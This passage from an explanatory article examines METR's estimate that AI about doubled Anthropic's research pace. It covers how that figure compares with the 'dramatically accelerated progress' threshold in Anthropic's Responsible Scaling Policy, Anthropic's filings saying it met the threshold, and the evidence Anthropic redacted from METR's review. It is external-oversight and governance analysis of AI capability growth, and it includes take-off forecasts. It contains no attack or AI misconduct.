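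Comparing stages of training would help, because AI probably speeds up some much more than others. If the stages where it helps most have also improved most, AI is likely to be the cause, whereas more staff or better management might improve them all. Bot Mutiny notes that METR's public report gives no figures for individual stages, either for the acceleration or for AI's share of it. Cotra says Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting most of the acceleration to AI.

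### Anthropic's threshold

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, that took effect in July 2026 defines a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In Cotra's summary, the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to be advancing at double the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to its research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

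Almost every term affects the result. METR compared Anthropic's pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. Suppose Anthropic averaged 14 points a year in that period but had once sustained 18, before AI helped much. A new pace of 28 would be twice the average but only about 1.6 times the fastest sustained rate. The policy also covers overall capabilities, so doubling the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks would not be enough if models improved more slowly at everything else.

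The condition about the cause is easier to meet because it requires only that AI be a plausible explanation. METR's estimate of 80% is uncertain, but it goes well beyond that requirement. AI also doesn't have to double progress by itself, as long as the total has doubled.

METR had already objected, in its review of the February 2026 risk report, that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility of a substantial acceleration well before AI could fully automate research. It also recommended that the company report evidence that would give earlier warning of progress than a staff survey does.

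Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report said AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. That statement compares Anthropic's pace with what it would be today without AI, whereas METR compared it with Anthropic's own past pace. The two comparisons can give different answers. If METR's October estimates are right and the contributions of the different causes add together, Anthropic's progress was twice its old rate but only 1.67 times what it would have been without AI.

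This difference doesn't fully explain the cautious public statement, because Anthropic's private estimate was already just below two. Brinsa reports that the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, which gave it some reason to say "not yet". But METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report, and thought "about two" would have been a more informative description. METR's objection seems right, because nobody can measure the pace of research well enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Placing the speed-up on one side of two suggests a precision the company didn't have.

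In its review of the August report, published on the same day as its assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. This is compatible with METR's view that those models may already have crossed the early-warning threshold, because the threshold is meant to give warning before the risks become high.

Anthropic's position then changed within about a week. In an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's assessment followed on 5 November, and a day later Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed the line. On 10 November, Anthropic filed a second amendment, saying it had determined that it met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress"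 and not on what it had observed from current models.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, says Anthropic doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it calls this assessment uncertain. Zinner argues that both documents can be true, since the system card assesses one model and the filing includes the company's expectations for later ones. The policy allows this because it covers progress that Anthropic either observes or expects.

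A threshold based on expectations gives earlier warning than one based on measurements. If a company's speed-up is now 1.7 and rising by 0.1 a month, it will reach 2 in three months, but confirming that by measurement will take several more models. However, outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a benchmark score. The November filing also doesn't confirm METR's estimate, because Anthropic could believe that its current speed-up is 1.5 and still expect to reach 2 soon. The prediction will become testable as Anthropic releases more models, but only if it keeps publishing AECI scores and the benchmarks don't saturate first.

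### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence to avoid helping other developers go faster, but it didn't fully control the text. METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also kept the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. If a chart shows which stage of training improved most, or which bottleneck did not matter, a competitor can use it to decide where to put its researchers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, also called the details commercially sensitive. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers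 had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

METR published a table of the kinds of evidence that it saw but couldn't describe. They include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This leaves readers with very different amounts of evidence for different claims:

| Claim | What readers can examine | What they can't |
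|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast | The AECI estimate, its interval and the range under other methods | Other internal measures of progress |
| The overall speed-up is about 2 | METR's general reasoning | Much of the evidence that METR weighed alongside the AECI |
| AI accounts for about 80% | The ruling on training compute and some remarks from interviews | METR's main reasons for the estimate |
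| No clear bottleneck will prevent further acceleration | The conclusion | The analysis of bottlenecks |

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This claim matters most for forecasts. Some forecasters extrapolate from it to an extremely fast take-off, but they can't see which bottlenecks METR considered or how strong the evidence against each one was.

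The redacted evidence may not be decisive. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that it has a stronger case than the one it could publish. That may be true of its overall judgement, since METR found the redacted material more informative than what remained. But METR made its estimate of 1.3 to 3 after seeing everything, so publishing the redacted material might not narrow that range much.

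Publication would let others check whether METR weighed the evidence well. A second team with the same access could instead estimate the speed-up and AI's share without knowing METR's answers, and Anthropic wouldn't have to show its data to competitors. If that team also found a speed-up of about 2 and an AI share of about 80%, readers could worry less that the result depends on one group's judgement. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress demand the full report, following the writer Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena the company.
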